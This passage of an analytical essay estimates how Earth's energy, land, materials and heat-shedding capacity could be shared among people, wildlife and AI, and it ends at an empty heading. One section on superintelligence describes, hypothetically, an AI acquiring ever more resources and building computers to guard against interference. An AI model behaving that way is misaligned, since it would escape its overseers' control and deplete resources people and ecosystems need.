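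In *Designing sustainability under Earth-system rate constraints* (Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues, 2026), the same team restates the argument in terms of speed. They accept that used materials can in principle be purified, but argue that with energy as diffuse as sunlight, industry cannot purify them as fast as it scatters them. Slower turnover would help, so they favour longer-lasting buildings and machines.

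Solar panels are a good test because Kleidon's proposal depends on them. A panel weighs about 11 kilograms per square metre, most of it glass. The 550,000 square kilometres of panels in Kleidon's proposal would weigh 6 billion tonnes. Replacing them every 30 years would take 0.2 billion tonnes a year, about 0.2 per cent of what the world now extracts and harvests. Halloy and colleagues (2025) put the energy needed to make electronic-grade silicon at about 10^10 joules per kilogram. With half a kilogram of it in each square metre, a panel would take five years to generate that much energy, but solar cells can use silicon of lower purity, which takes far less energy to make. Frames, cables and batteries add to the mass, and silver and copper could become scarce, but neither the energy nor the total mass looks prohibitive.

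The argument gives good reason to doubt that today's industry could run for millennia, but much weaker reason to think that no metal-based industry could. Halloy and colleagues leave open how fast a sustainable one might run. Their case would be stronger if they estimated that rate for even one metal.

Phosphorus is harder to divide than most metals because nothing can replace it in living cells. It forms no gas that could carry it from the sea back to land, so ecosystems depend on the slow weathering of rock, which supplies on the order of 1,000 kilograms a second worldwide. Farmers now spread about 580 kilograms a second of mined phosphorus on their fields, and much of it washes away. Known reserves of phosphate rock would last about 300 years at the present rate of mining, and recovering phosphorus from sewage and manure would make them last longer.

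Nitrogen is plentiful in the air, but fixing it takes energy, and the fixed nitrogen then causes pollution. By the team's figures, about four units escape into the environment for every one that ends up in food. They estimate that today's farmland could feed about 13 billion people on today's diets with industrial fertiliser, and between 4 and 12 billion without it.

### Measuring what people take

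HANPP, the human appropriation of plant growth, adds what people prevent by changing the land to what they harvest:

HANPP = (potential growth − actual growth) + harvest

Potential growth is what the natural vegetation would produce on the same land. Suppose a hectare of forest would grow 6 tonnes of carbon a year. A wheat field in its place grows 5, and the farmer removes 3 of those as grain and straw. HANPP is (6 − 5) + 3 = 4 tonnes, or 67 per cent, and the 2 tonnes left in roots and stubble feed other organisms. If someone paves the hectare, HANPP is 6 tonnes, or 100 per cent, even though nothing is harvested.

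HANPP can also be negative. If a farmer irrigates a hectare of desert that would otherwise grow half a tonne, so that it grows 6 tonnes, and harvests 5, HANPP is (0.5 − 6) + 5 = −0.5 tonnes. Other species then have half a tonne more to eat than before. This is a small-scale example of Kleidon's solution. It also shows a weakness of HANPP, which counts a tonne of stubble in an irrigated field as equal to a tonne of desert shrubs.

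### Is there a safe level?

The planetary-boundaries framework is an attempt to estimate how much pressure Earth can take. It sets boundaries for nine processes, such as climate change and freshwater use. The risk of serious damage starts to rise once a boundary is crossed. For human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP), the boundary is 10 per cent of pre-industrial plant growth on land, and high risk begins at 20 per cent. PBScience's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025), an annual assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, puts the current figure at 30 per cent. It also puts farm use of phosphorus and nitrogen at nearly three times their boundaries, and finds that people have crossed seven of the nine boundaries.

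*Planetary Health Check 2026* (Caesar and Rockström, 2026) updated the assessment in September. The companion site, Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026), now gives HANPP as 21 per cent, only just inside the high-risk zone. The large apparent improvement is probably due to a change of method, because the site also puts forest cover at 64 per cent of its original extent, up from 59 per cent a year earlier, and forests cannot regrow that fast. Sangomla (2026) reports in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* that the new edition still shows all seven crossed boundaries getting worse. It seems best to treat present HANPP as between 21 and 30 per cent.

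With Kleidon's total of 112 TW, that range is 24 to 34 TW. The food that eight billion people eat supplies 0.8 TW, so people harvest or prevent 30 to 40 joules of plant growth for every joule they eat. The 10 per cent boundary would allow about 11 TW. For ten billion people, that would be 11 joules for every joule eaten, which would also have to cover timber, cotton and biofuels.

A global average doesn't show where the damage is. Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues (2025) mapped it in *Breaching planetary boundaries* using LPJmL, a computer model of how vegetation grows and exchanges water and carbon with its surroundings. The model divides the land into cells half a degree across, about 55 kilometres at the equator, and runs year by year from 1600. For each cell they calculated HANPP and EcoRisk, a measure of how far the vegetation and its flows of water, carbon and nitrogen have shifted from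 their earlier state. EcoRisk can detect damage from climate change even where nobody farms.

Stenzel and colleagues set safety thresholds by comparing HANPP and EcoRisk with independent indicators of ecosystem health. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Biointegrity data viewer*, a cell leaves the safe zone when HANPP passes 5 per cent or EcoRisk passes 0.35, and becomes high-risk at 23 per cent or 0.55. By these standards, 60 per cent of all land is outside the safe zone, and 38 per cent is at high risk.

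Those numbers depend heavily on the thresholds, which Stenzel, Breier and colleagues (2024) had called provisional in an earlier abstract. Almost any productive field takes more than 5 per cent of potential growth, so a world with farming must have a good deal of land outside the safe zone. Dividing up the land depends on how much of it can be outside that zone before the planet as a whole suffers. Stenzel and colleagues say that research has not yet found that limit.

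The ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm argued in 2018 that there is no good evidence for a global tipping point in biodiversity, and that announcing a safe limit encourages people to destroy nature up to that limit. Halloy and colleagues, who use the planetary boundaries framework, concede that its boundaries are hard to quantify and that counting species does not capture biodiversity.

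By the framework's own reconstruction, people crossed the 10 per cent line in the late nineteenth century, when there were fewer than two billion of them. Defenders of the line can fairly reply that a boundary marks rising risk rather than sudden collapse, and that ecosystems respond slowly. But that makes 10 per cent a cautious choice rather than a measured requirement. The evidence that people are taking too much is much stronger than the evidence for that exact limit, since extinctions are running at ten or more times the framework's safe rate.

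### Land for wildlife

Conservationists usually express the needs of other species as a share of land. In December 2022, governments agreed at a UN conference in Montreal to conserve 30 per cent of the world's land and 30 per cent of its seas by 2030. Protected areas covered between 17 and 18 per cent of land in 2024. The 30 per cent figure came from negotiation, and few ecologists regard it as enough.

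In a 2022 paper in *Science*, James Allan and colleagues estimated how much land is needed to conserve about 35,000 animal species. They added together existing protected areas, other important sites for biodiversity and land that is still ecologically intact, then calculated the smallest extra area that would give each species enough of its range to survive. The total was 64.7 million square kilometres, or 44 per cent of all land. About 1.8 billion people live there, so they call for "conservation attention", which can include farming and Indigenous management, rather than closing all of it to people.

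In his 2016 book *Half-Earth*, the biologist Edward O. Wilson proposed setting aside half the planet for nature. He relied on the species–area relation, an empirical rule that the number of species in a region grows with roughly the fourth root of its area. If wildlife keeps a fraction f of its habitat, the share of species that eventually survives is about f^0.25. Keeping half would therefore save about 84% of species (0.5^0.25 ≈ 0.84). The table applies this formula to each target.

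| Share of land | Area (million km²) | Species surviving by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 17.6 per cent (protected in 2024) | 26 | 65 per cent |
| 30 per cent (UN target) | 45 | 74 per cent |
| 44 per cent (Allan and colleagues) | 65 | 81 per cent |
| 50 per cent (Half-Earth) | 75 | 84 per cent |

The formula assumes that conservationists pick the land at random and that nothing wild survives outside it. Both assumptions are too pessimistic. Allan and colleagues chose their 44 per cent to include the places that species need, so it should save far more than 81 per cent of them, though a badly chosen half could save fewer. Many species also live on farms and in managed forests. Still, the curve has no threshold at 30 or 50 per cent. Each extra area of land saves some more species, so where to stop depends on how many losses people are willing to accept.

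If ten billion people each used as much farmland as people do today, Half-Earth would leave no room for towns or timber plantations. Of the world's 149 million square kilometres of land, ice covers about 16 million, which leaves 133 million. Farms would take 58 million of that and wildlife the other 75 million. In practice the shortage would be worse, because farms already occupy much of the most fertile land and many species need that land too. In the efficient case of Vélez-Henao and colleagues, with less meat, ten billion people would need only about 27 million, leaving some 31 million after land is set aside for wildlife.

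The same change would lower HANPP. If HANPP fell in proportion to farmland, which would shrink from today's 48 million square kilometres to 27 million, it would drop from 21–30 per cent to about 12–17 per cent. This is a crude estimate, because higher yields take more plant growth from each hectare and forestry also contributes to HANPP. It suggests that a careful diet could make room for Half-Earth but still leave HANPP above the 10 per cent boundary. Reaching the boundary would probably mean producing some food from electricity instead of in fields.

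## How much energy and material AI could use

AI has no minimum requirement for energy and materials like those of people and the biosphere. Its operators can store the software on a disk, switch off the computers and start again years later, and in the meantime it needs almost no energy or materials. An estimate of its share therefore has to be based on what AI uses now and what would make that use grow or stop growing.

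### What data centres use now

AI runs in data centres, large buildings full of computers that also handle email, video, banking and most other online services. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that they used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is an average power of

485 TWh ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 55 GW

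Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) puts data centres' share of the world's electricity use at 1.5 per cent. Data centres that specialise in AI used about a third of that electricity, 155 TWh, or 18 GW on average. That is between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of the world's primary energy.

Other estimates are higher. The Energy Institute's review gives 788 TWh for all data centres, and Our World in Data attributes almost two-thirds of the difference from the IEA's figure to cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW. This is more than 18 GW partly because Epoch AI assumes all the chips are installed and running at full power, and partly because the stock of chips grew fast during the year.

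The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres will use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, with use by AI-focused data centres tripling. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the agency's November 2026 outlook rounds the total up to about 1,000 TWh, an average of 114 GW. These projections assume that slow grid connections and shortages of transformers, gas turbines and memory chips will limit construction.

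In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) extends recent trends and finds that AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 GW by 2030. The IEA projects an average of 53 GW for AI-focused centres worldwide. Even if Ostrovsky's figure is right and all other countries together add the same amount, AI would use about 1 per cent as much power as people use now.

### Water and materials

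Data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and many get rid of it by evaporating water. A kilowatt-hour is 3,600 kilojoules, and evaporating a litre of water takes about 2,500 kilojoules, so cooling entirely by evaporation uses about 1.4 litres per kilowatt-hour. Centres that blow the heat into the air with fans use far less water and somewhat more electricity.

In a 2025 report, *Energy and AI*, the IEA put the total at about 560 billion litres a year, including the water that power stations and chip factories consume on behalf of data centres. People withdraw about 7,000 times as much fresh water from rivers and aquifers. Working desalination plants use about 12 kilojoules per litre, three times Kleidon's figure, which is close to the theoretical minimum. At that rate, replacing all 560 billion litres with desalinated seawater would take

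5.6 × 10^11 L × 12,000 J/L ÷ 3.15 × 10^7 s ≈ 210 MW

or about 0.4 per cent of the power that data centres already draw. Water can still be a serious problem for a town or a farming district that shares a dry river basin with a data centre, but it does not limit AI on a world scale.

The chips themselves weigh very little. The silicon in the main processor of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has an area of about 8 square centimetres and is less than a millimetre thick, so it weighs roughly 1.5 grams. By early 2026 the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If all of them were H100s, their main processors would contain about 22 tonnes of silicon. Making chips takes far more material than ends up in them. Eric Williams and colleagues calculated in 2002 that a 2-gram memory chip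 required 1.6 kilograms of fossil fuel, 72 grams of chemicals and 32 kilograms of water.

Most of the mass is in the equipment around the chips. A rack of AI servers is about the size of a large refrigerator and can weigh more than a pick-up truck, according to the IEA. The racks sit in concrete and steel buildings with transformers, batteries, pumps and a lot of copper cable. A common industry estimate is 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt of capacity, so a terawatt of data centres would contain 27 million tonnes, a little more than the world mines in a year. In average sunlight, supplying that terawatt would take 26,000 square kilometres of solar panels, which would weigh nearly 300 million tonnes.

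Supplies of some minor metals look more constrained than copper supplies. The IEA's 2025 report estimated that data centres in 2030 would need about 2 per cent of the copper and silicon the world then used, but 11 per cent of the gallium, a metal used in power electronics. China refines nearly all gallium. The metal is a by-product of aluminium production, and refiners could recover much more of it if the price rose, so the short-term risk comes more from politics than from geological scarcity.

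### Chips and brains

Comparing chips with brains is one way to estimate how much energy AI would need to do a given amount of thinking. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Chip speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a simple step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. An H100 chip runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s. Its rated power is 700 watts, but less than half the power of an AI data centre reaches the chips, as Ostrovsky points out. Dividing Epoch AI's 30 GW by 15 million H100-equivalents gives 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and everything else.

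Any estimate of the brain's computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) is a guess about how many operations a computer would need to do the same job, because brains do not do floating-point arithmetic. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the main methods in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. The simplest is to count signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and about once a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough.

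Simulating a particular brain in detail would take much more computing power. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that it would take 10^18 FLOP/s to model every nerve cell as a simple spiking unit, and 10^22 to include the electrical behaviour of each cell's branches. The table applies the lower estimates to today's hardware.

| Computation per brain (FLOP/s) | Power per brain-equivalent | Eight billion of them (TW) |
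|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 20 W | 0.16 |
| 10^15 | 2 kW | 16 |
| 10^17 | 200 kW | 1,600 |
| 10^18 | 2 MW | 16,000 |

If chips become twice as efficient, which should not take long, the middle estimate falls to 1 kilowatt. A population of AIs that could do as much thinking as everyone now alive would then use

8 × 10^9 × 1,000 W = 8 TW

That is 145 times what data centres use today, but less than half of what people use. It would take about 220 million tonnes of copper, or nine years of mining. At this level of efficiency, an AI would use about one kilowatt, roughly what a person would need for a decent standard of living with food made by microbes.

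The 8 TW figure could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. Computing speed is also a poor guide to ability. Training a recent frontier model takes about 10^26 operations, according to Ostrovsky, whereas a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would do only 6 × 10^23 in its first 20 years. Today's AI therefore seems to learn much less efficiently than people do, though millions of copies can share the results of one training run.

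Energy per task gives a second comparison, which doesn't depend on guesses about the brain. Our World in Data reports that a typical chatbot question uses about 0.3 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for 54 seconds. Its figure for a request to an AI agent that reasons through a task in many steps is about 50 watt-hours, counting only the chips. That would run a brain for two and a half hours. But the average person uses 2.4 kilowatts in all, including heating and transport, and at that rate 50 watt-hours lasts 75 seconds. If the agent saves someone even ten minutes of work, it uses less energy than the person would in that time. But the person keeps using energy whether or not the agent does the work, so the agent's use adds to the total.

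### How far efficiency could go

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. A bit is either 0 or 1. Erasing it means resetting it to 0 whatever it was before, so that two possible states become one. Since the laws of physics do not let information simply vanish, the lost distinction has to go into the surroundings as heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that the heat is at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, 300 kelvin, that is

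1.38 × 10^-23 J/K × 300 K × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 J

Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested this in 2012 with a tiny glass bead that a laser could hold in either of two positions. As they moved the bead more slowly, the heat from erasing its position fell towards Landauer's value but stayed above it.

An H100 uses 700 watts to perform 10^15 operations a second, or 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation. That is about 240 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. This ratio overstates the room for improvement, because one operation on ordinary hardware erases many bits. If it erases 1,000, the ratio falls to about 240,000.

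Silicon chips will probably run into other limits first. They represent bits as electric charge, which has to be large enough to distinguish 0 from 1 reliably. Moving charge along wires takes energy, and some charge leaks away even when a transistor is off. In 2023, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu added up these losses and estimated that ordinary silicon processors could eventually perform about 4.7 × 10^15 very low-precision operations per joule, roughly 200 times as many as the best chips of the time. That gain would reduce the power used in the 8 TW example to 40 GW, less than data centres use now.

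Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough of its intermediate results to run backwards, could in theory use less energy per step. But it would have to run slowly, and nobody has built a useful one. Cooling an ordinary computer lowers the minimum energy it needs, but on Earth the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the cooling saved. A computer in deep space could keep some of the saving because it could radiate its heat at a lower temperature.

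### Why efficiency has not cut the total

We can't work out from this how much energy AI will use, because people do more computing when it gets cheaper. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Energy per task has fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, yet AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

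Economists call this the rebound effect. Let e be the energy needed for one task, and suppose the number of tasks people run is proportional to e^−ε, where the elasticity ε measures how strongly they respond to lower costs. Total energy is the number of tasks times e, so

total energy ∝ e^(1−ε)

Greater efficiency reduces total energy use if ε is less than 1 and increases it if ε is more than 1. Since e fell to a tenth while total energy use rose by half, the amount of work must have grown 15-fold, which makes ε about 1.2 (log 15 ÷ log 10). This estimate is crude because it attributes all of that growth to efficiency, when people also used more AI in 2025 because the models were better and more widely known. It also treats one large task as equivalent to many small ones.

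AI's energy use depends heavily on the size of the tasks it performs. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) calculates that today's data centres have enough electricity to generate more text than all the world's adults could read. A rough check supports this. At 0.3 watt-hours per chatbot answer, their 485 TWh a year could produce about 760 answers a day for every adult, which would take 15 hours to read at 300 words each. Kauf therefore argues that the projected growth depends on new uses such as agents, which can take hundreds of times more energy per request. Ostrovsky describes the same pattern in model development, where companies have used efficiency gains to build larger models, and the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year.

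Nachtrieb and Smith project that AI will use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. They assume growth of 15 per cent a year, the recent rate for data centres as a whole, and count all data-centre electricity as AI's. They also seem to assume that other demand stays flat. If it keeps growing at 3 per cent a year, AI would not match it until the late 2050s. At 15 per cent a year, data centres would reach 8 TW in 33 years. AI-focused data centres alone would reach that level in 15 years if their electricity use kept growing by half every year.

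### Machines that build machines

Human labour limits how fast power stations, chip factories and cables can be built, which might make growth at those rates look impossible. If robots could do all the physical work, including making more robots, the limit would be how quickly the whole system of robots, factories and mines could copy itself.

Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, used two methods to estimate this doubling time, and both gave about a year. The estimates assume today's machines and materials, but unlimited cheap AI to direct them. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

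The method it trusts more starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If factories devoted all of that output to making more factories, they would replace their own value in

5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster, but Forethought then adjusts the estimate back towards a year to allow for factors that the simple ratio leaves out. The main weakness is that factories buy ore, electricity and transport from other industries, whose output and equipment would have to double too. Also, much of the $2.6 trillion is food, medicine and other goods, and a plant that makes biscuits cannot switch to making lathes. The speed-up from AI is a judgement with no direct evidence to support it.

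Forethought's other method estimates how long a human-shaped robot would take to earn its purchase price. A robot that cost $50,000 and did work worth $120,000 a year would do so in five months. Forethought's own basic calculation also gives about five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years, then halves it because AI would replace much of the human labour included in the robot's price. The estimate assumes robots that work as well as very productive people, which nobody can buy yet. Wages for physical work would probably fall as robots multiplied, so each robot would take longer to pay for itself. If the factories that make motors and gearboxes were already full, a robot could also earn the price of another before that one could be built.

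After these calculations, Forethought widens its estimate to "a few years", which seems safer given such rough evidence. It also expects the pace to increase with experience. In other industries, costs have typically halved after output doubled between one and five times. Suppose robots double in a year at first and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the next three nine months. Even an endless series would fit within six years, though something would stop the acceleration well before then. Forethought uses animals as a guide to how fast robots could physically double, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

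An industrial system that used 1 TW and doubled every year would, after about 17 years, need more power than all the sunlight Earth intercepts, and its waste heat would be a problem much sooner. Even if it doubled only every five years, it would use about 1,000 TW after 50 years, so slow construction would delay very large AI demand by decades at most. Material limits are harder to judge. Forethought expects energy to run short first, because capable machines could be made mostly of carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, as living bodies are. Today's robots need copper and rare-earth magnets, so this argument depends on technology that nobody has.

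### Whether demand levels off

The best reason to expect AI's demand to level off is that people can only use so much. Artificial light is an encouraging precedent. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson found that when light became cheaper in nineteenth-century Britain, people used so much more that they spent more on it, with elasticity peaking at about 1.7. By the early 2000s, the elasticity had fallen to about 0.5 because most rooms were already bright enough. Reading has a similar limit, as Kauf's calculation shows. If an economy used AI only to serve people, AI use per person would presumably approach a level beyond which more made little difference. The IEA finds that the extra economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1 to 4 per cent by 2035.

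Extra computing also brings diminishing gains. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls roughly as the 0.05 power of the computing used to train it. Ten times the computing reduces the error by 11 per cent, and halving the error takes a million times as much. Most of the cost of computing is hardware. An H100 chip at 2 kilowatts uses about $1,400 of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the chip itself costs around $30,000 and lasts perhaps five years. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the yearly cost by only about a fifth, so scarce energy would do little to restrain an AI company that could afford the chips.

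Diminishing returns slow growth only if the remaining gains are not worth having, and in a contest even a small advantage can be worth a great deal. If two firms are competing to find a drug, or two armies are trying to break each other's codes, each has a reason to keep adding computing power as long as the other does. Once AIs write most of their text for other AIs, human reading speed no longer limits how much they write.

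*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) develops the competitive argument furthest, through a thought experiment about AIs that serve the market exactly as their makers intend. Firms grow mainly by reinvesting what they keep after paying wages, owners and taxes, so those that pay out less and reinvest more come to dominate, whatever anyone in them wants. Superintelligent management would make such firms extremely efficient, but they would use every saving to grow. The result could be an extreme rebound in resource use that wrecks the environment, even if the AIs are neither hostile nor greedy.

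The conclusion depends on Pueyo's assumption that governments barely restrain markets, but real governments tax, regulate and sometimes ban. Pueyo also makes a comparison with ecosystems, which suggests that AI's energy use could level off. When an ecosystem reaches the limits of its environment, total growth stops, and species that process more information often replace simpler ones. AI might likewise keep improving without using more energy. But in that comparison, competition stops raising total use only when no more resources are available, and by then the needs of people and other species would already be under pressure.

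A superintelligence that controlled its own resources could keep growing without a market, and whether it did would depend on its goals. An AI that wanted to prove one theorem could stop when it had the proof, while one that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible would always have a use for more energy. Steve Omohundro and later Bostrom argued that most goals give an AI some reason to acquire resources, because resources help with almost anything. Even the AI with a single theorem might build more computers to recheck the proof or guard against interference. The benefits of this shrink quickly, so an AI that placed even a small value on leaving things alone would soon stop. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a superintelligence has such goals.

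Present use is weak evidence about which case is more likely, because almost all of it comes from companies selling services to people. AI as a product for human customers could well level off within a few terawatts, but competition between AI-run firms or an open-ended goal would give no reason to stop there. No single figure covers both possibilities, so the budget has to include three cases: about 0.1 TW for 2030, 8 TW for a machine population that matches humanity, and AI using everything it could reach.

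## How much of AI's demand Earth can carry

Nearly all the energy a data centre uses, whatever the source, ends up as heat. Earth can lose heat only by radiating it to space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. People, other species and AI therefore share Earth's capacity to shed heat, which could run short long before energy does.

So far people use very little of it. Spreading 20 TW over Earth's whole surface gives

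20 × 10^12 W ÷ 5.1 × 10^14 m² ≈ 0.04 W/m²

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) gives the same figure. Data centres account for about 0.0001 of it. *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025) puts present waste heat at 0.1 watts per square metre, but that would take 51 TW, two and a half times what people use.

Greenhouse gases currently warm the planet far more than waste heat does. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that all human influences on the climate added up to 3.10 watts per square metre in 2025, nearly 80 times as much as waste heat. Human-caused warming had reached 1.37 °C by then and was rising by 0.27 °C a decade. Carbon dioxide keeps trapping heat for centuries after the fuel has burned, whereas the effect of waste heat depends on how much power is in use at the time.

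### From watts to degrees

By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, each square metre of a surface radiates σT⁴ watts, where T is its absolute temperature and σ is 5.67 × 10^-8. Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre on average. A bare planet would radiate that much at 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. Earth's surface averages 288 kelvin, or 15 °C, because greenhouse gases send part of the heat back down. Balbi and Lingam represent this with a factor τ, the fraction of the surface's radiation that in effect escapes, and add the waste heat Q to the sunlight:

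absorbed sunlight + Q = τσT⁴

Today's temperature makes τ about 0.61. If τ stays the same and machines add 1 watt per square metre, the surface has to warm to

T = 288 K × (239 ÷ 238)^(1/4) ≈ 288.3 K

That is only 0.3 °C, but τ would not stay the same. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Ice melts and exposes darker ground and sea, and clouds change. In the simple formula, each degree of warming lets Earth shed an extra 3.3 watts per square metre. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the UN climate panel's last full assessment, find that with all the feedbacks the figure is only about 1.16, with a range from 0.51 to 1.81. They also estimate that doubling carbon dioxide adds 3.93 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by 3 °C, which gives

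3 °C ÷ 3.93 W/m² ≈ 0.76 °C per W/m²

Their likely range for the warming, 2.5 to 4 °C, corresponds to 0.64 to 1.02 °C per watt per square metre. These figures come from research on greenhouse gases, and heat from machines might have a slightly different effect because it is released at the surface and in a few places. Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with climate simulations that Mark Flanner published in 2009. For the United States and western Europe in 2100, with 1.2 watts per square metre of waste heat, the formula gives 0.36 °C and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C, which at least confirms that the formula's estimate is too low.

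Waste heat of 1.7 × 10^15 W, equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth intercepts, would add 3.3 watts per square metre. With feedbacks, this would warm Earth by about 2.5 °C, and probably between 2 and 3.4 °C. An estimate on an online forum gives only 0.7 °C. It appears to come from the fourth-power law, since radiating 1 per cent more heat needs a temperature about a quarter of 1 per cent higher. But Earth absorbs only 70 per cent of the sunlight it intercepts, so the waste heat is 1.4 per cent of the heat it now sheds. Correcting that gives 1.0 °C before feedbacks.

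### A usable ceiling

Every 51 TW of added heat equals 0.1 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. The table gives the eventual warming at several levels of added heat, using 0.76 °C per watt per square metre. The oceans would take centuries to warm fully, but much of the temperature rise would come within decades.

| Heat added | TW | W/m² | Warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's energy use | 20 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
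| Cautious ceiling | 51 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Ten billion people at rich-country rates | 100 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Loose ceiling | 510 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 per cent of intercepted sunlight | 1,700 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Physics alone doesn't determine which of these limits is right. Adding 51 TW of waste heat would cause as much warming as three years at the present rate, which seems tolerable. Adding 510 TW would bring total warming above 2 °C even if greenhouse warming stopped today, so it is a reasonable outer limit unless people first remove a good deal of carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide people have already added has the same heating effect as 1,200 TW of waste heat, or 2.37 watts per square metre.

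If ten billion people used 10 to 30 TW, the cautious ceiling would leave roughly 20 to 40 TW for AI. A machine population matching humanity might use 8 TW, which is well within that range. If everyone lived as people in rich countries do now, human energy use alone could add twice the heat the cautious ceiling allows. Even then, the loose ceiling would leave 410 TW for AI, enough for 410 billion brain-equivalents at 1 kilowatt each.

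Waste heat can be a problem for a town long before it affects the planet. Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, report that waste heat ranges from a few watts per square metre in suburbs to several hundred in dense city centres. A data-centre campus that draws a gigawatt on 4 square kilometres gives off 250 watts per square metre, more than the ground receives from sunlight on average.

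Yet the planetary formula does not apply to a campus or a city, because air carries heat away from them, whereas Earth as a whole can lose heat only to space. Li and colleagues describe an 1878 calculation that heat from coal and human bodies should warm London by 1.4 °C an hour, or more than 30 °C in a day. London stayed far cooler because nearly all of that heat escaped to its surroundings.

### Which power sources add heat

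The ceiling applies to added heat, which can be more or less than the electricity users receive. Burning coal or splitting uranium releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. A typical power station turns a third of it into electricity, so each watt of electricity adds about 3 watts of heat, two at the power station and one where people use it. Fusion plants that boil water to drive turbines would do slightly better at best. If AI ran on fission, its 8 TW of electricity would add 24 TW of heat, and the cautious ceiling would allow only 17 TW of electricity in total.

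Power beamed from space also adds heat, because the sunlight would otherwise have missed Earth. With a receiver that is 80 per cent efficient, each watt of electricity adds 1.25 watts of heat. Mirrors in orbit that shone extra sunlight onto ordinary solar panels would add much more. A 20 per cent efficient panel needs 5 watts of light for each watt of electricity, and nearly all of that light would become additional heat.

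Wind turbines and dams add little heat overall, because friction would turn the energy of wind and falling water into heat anyway. They mostly change where that happens. But taking a large share of the wind's energy would alter the weather, and wind carries far less energy than sunlight.

Solar panels on the ground use light that has already reached Earth, but they are usually darker than what they cover. If a panel reflects less than the ground did, Earth absorbs more sunlight overall. The extra heat for each watt of electricity is

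(ground reflectivity − panel reflectivity) ÷ panel efficiency

Bright desert sand reflects about 35 per cent of sunlight and a solar panel about 10 per cent, so a panel in the desert absorbs an extra 25 per cent. At 20 per cent efficiency, each watt of electricity it generates can add as much as 0.25 ÷ 0.2 = 1.25 watts of heat, the same as a watt beamed from space. Over forest that reflects 15 per cent, the figure is 0.25 watts. The sea reflects only about 6 per cent, so floating panels would cool the planet slightly. The figures for land are a little high because air and clouds would have absorbed some of the reflected light.

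Balbi and Lingam give a lower figure for solar power, at most 0.3 watts of heat per watt used. They assume perfect panels, which they acknowledge makes this a lower bound. They also use the reflectivity of the whole planet, which comes mostly from clouds. But even with real panels on bright sand, solar power adds no more than about half as much heat as fission or fusion.

Better design would reduce the heating from solar power. Doubling a panel's efficiency halves the heat per watt. *Thermal emissions and climate change* (2008) proposes solar cells that reflect the wavelengths they cannot convert, which could make the cells brighter than the ground beneath. It also suggests replacing dark surfaces elsewhere with bright ones to offset the heat. If the collectors were 50 per cent efficient, the bright area would need to be only about a tenth of the collecting area.

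A more drastic option is to block some sunlight before Earth absorbs it. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the air and shades in space. A 1 per cent cut in sunlight, the most the biosphere can readily spare, would offset about 1,200 TW of waste heat. It would also reduce rainfall, and if the shading failed while the machines kept running, Earth would be exposed to the full heating at once.

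### How soon growth would reach the ceiling

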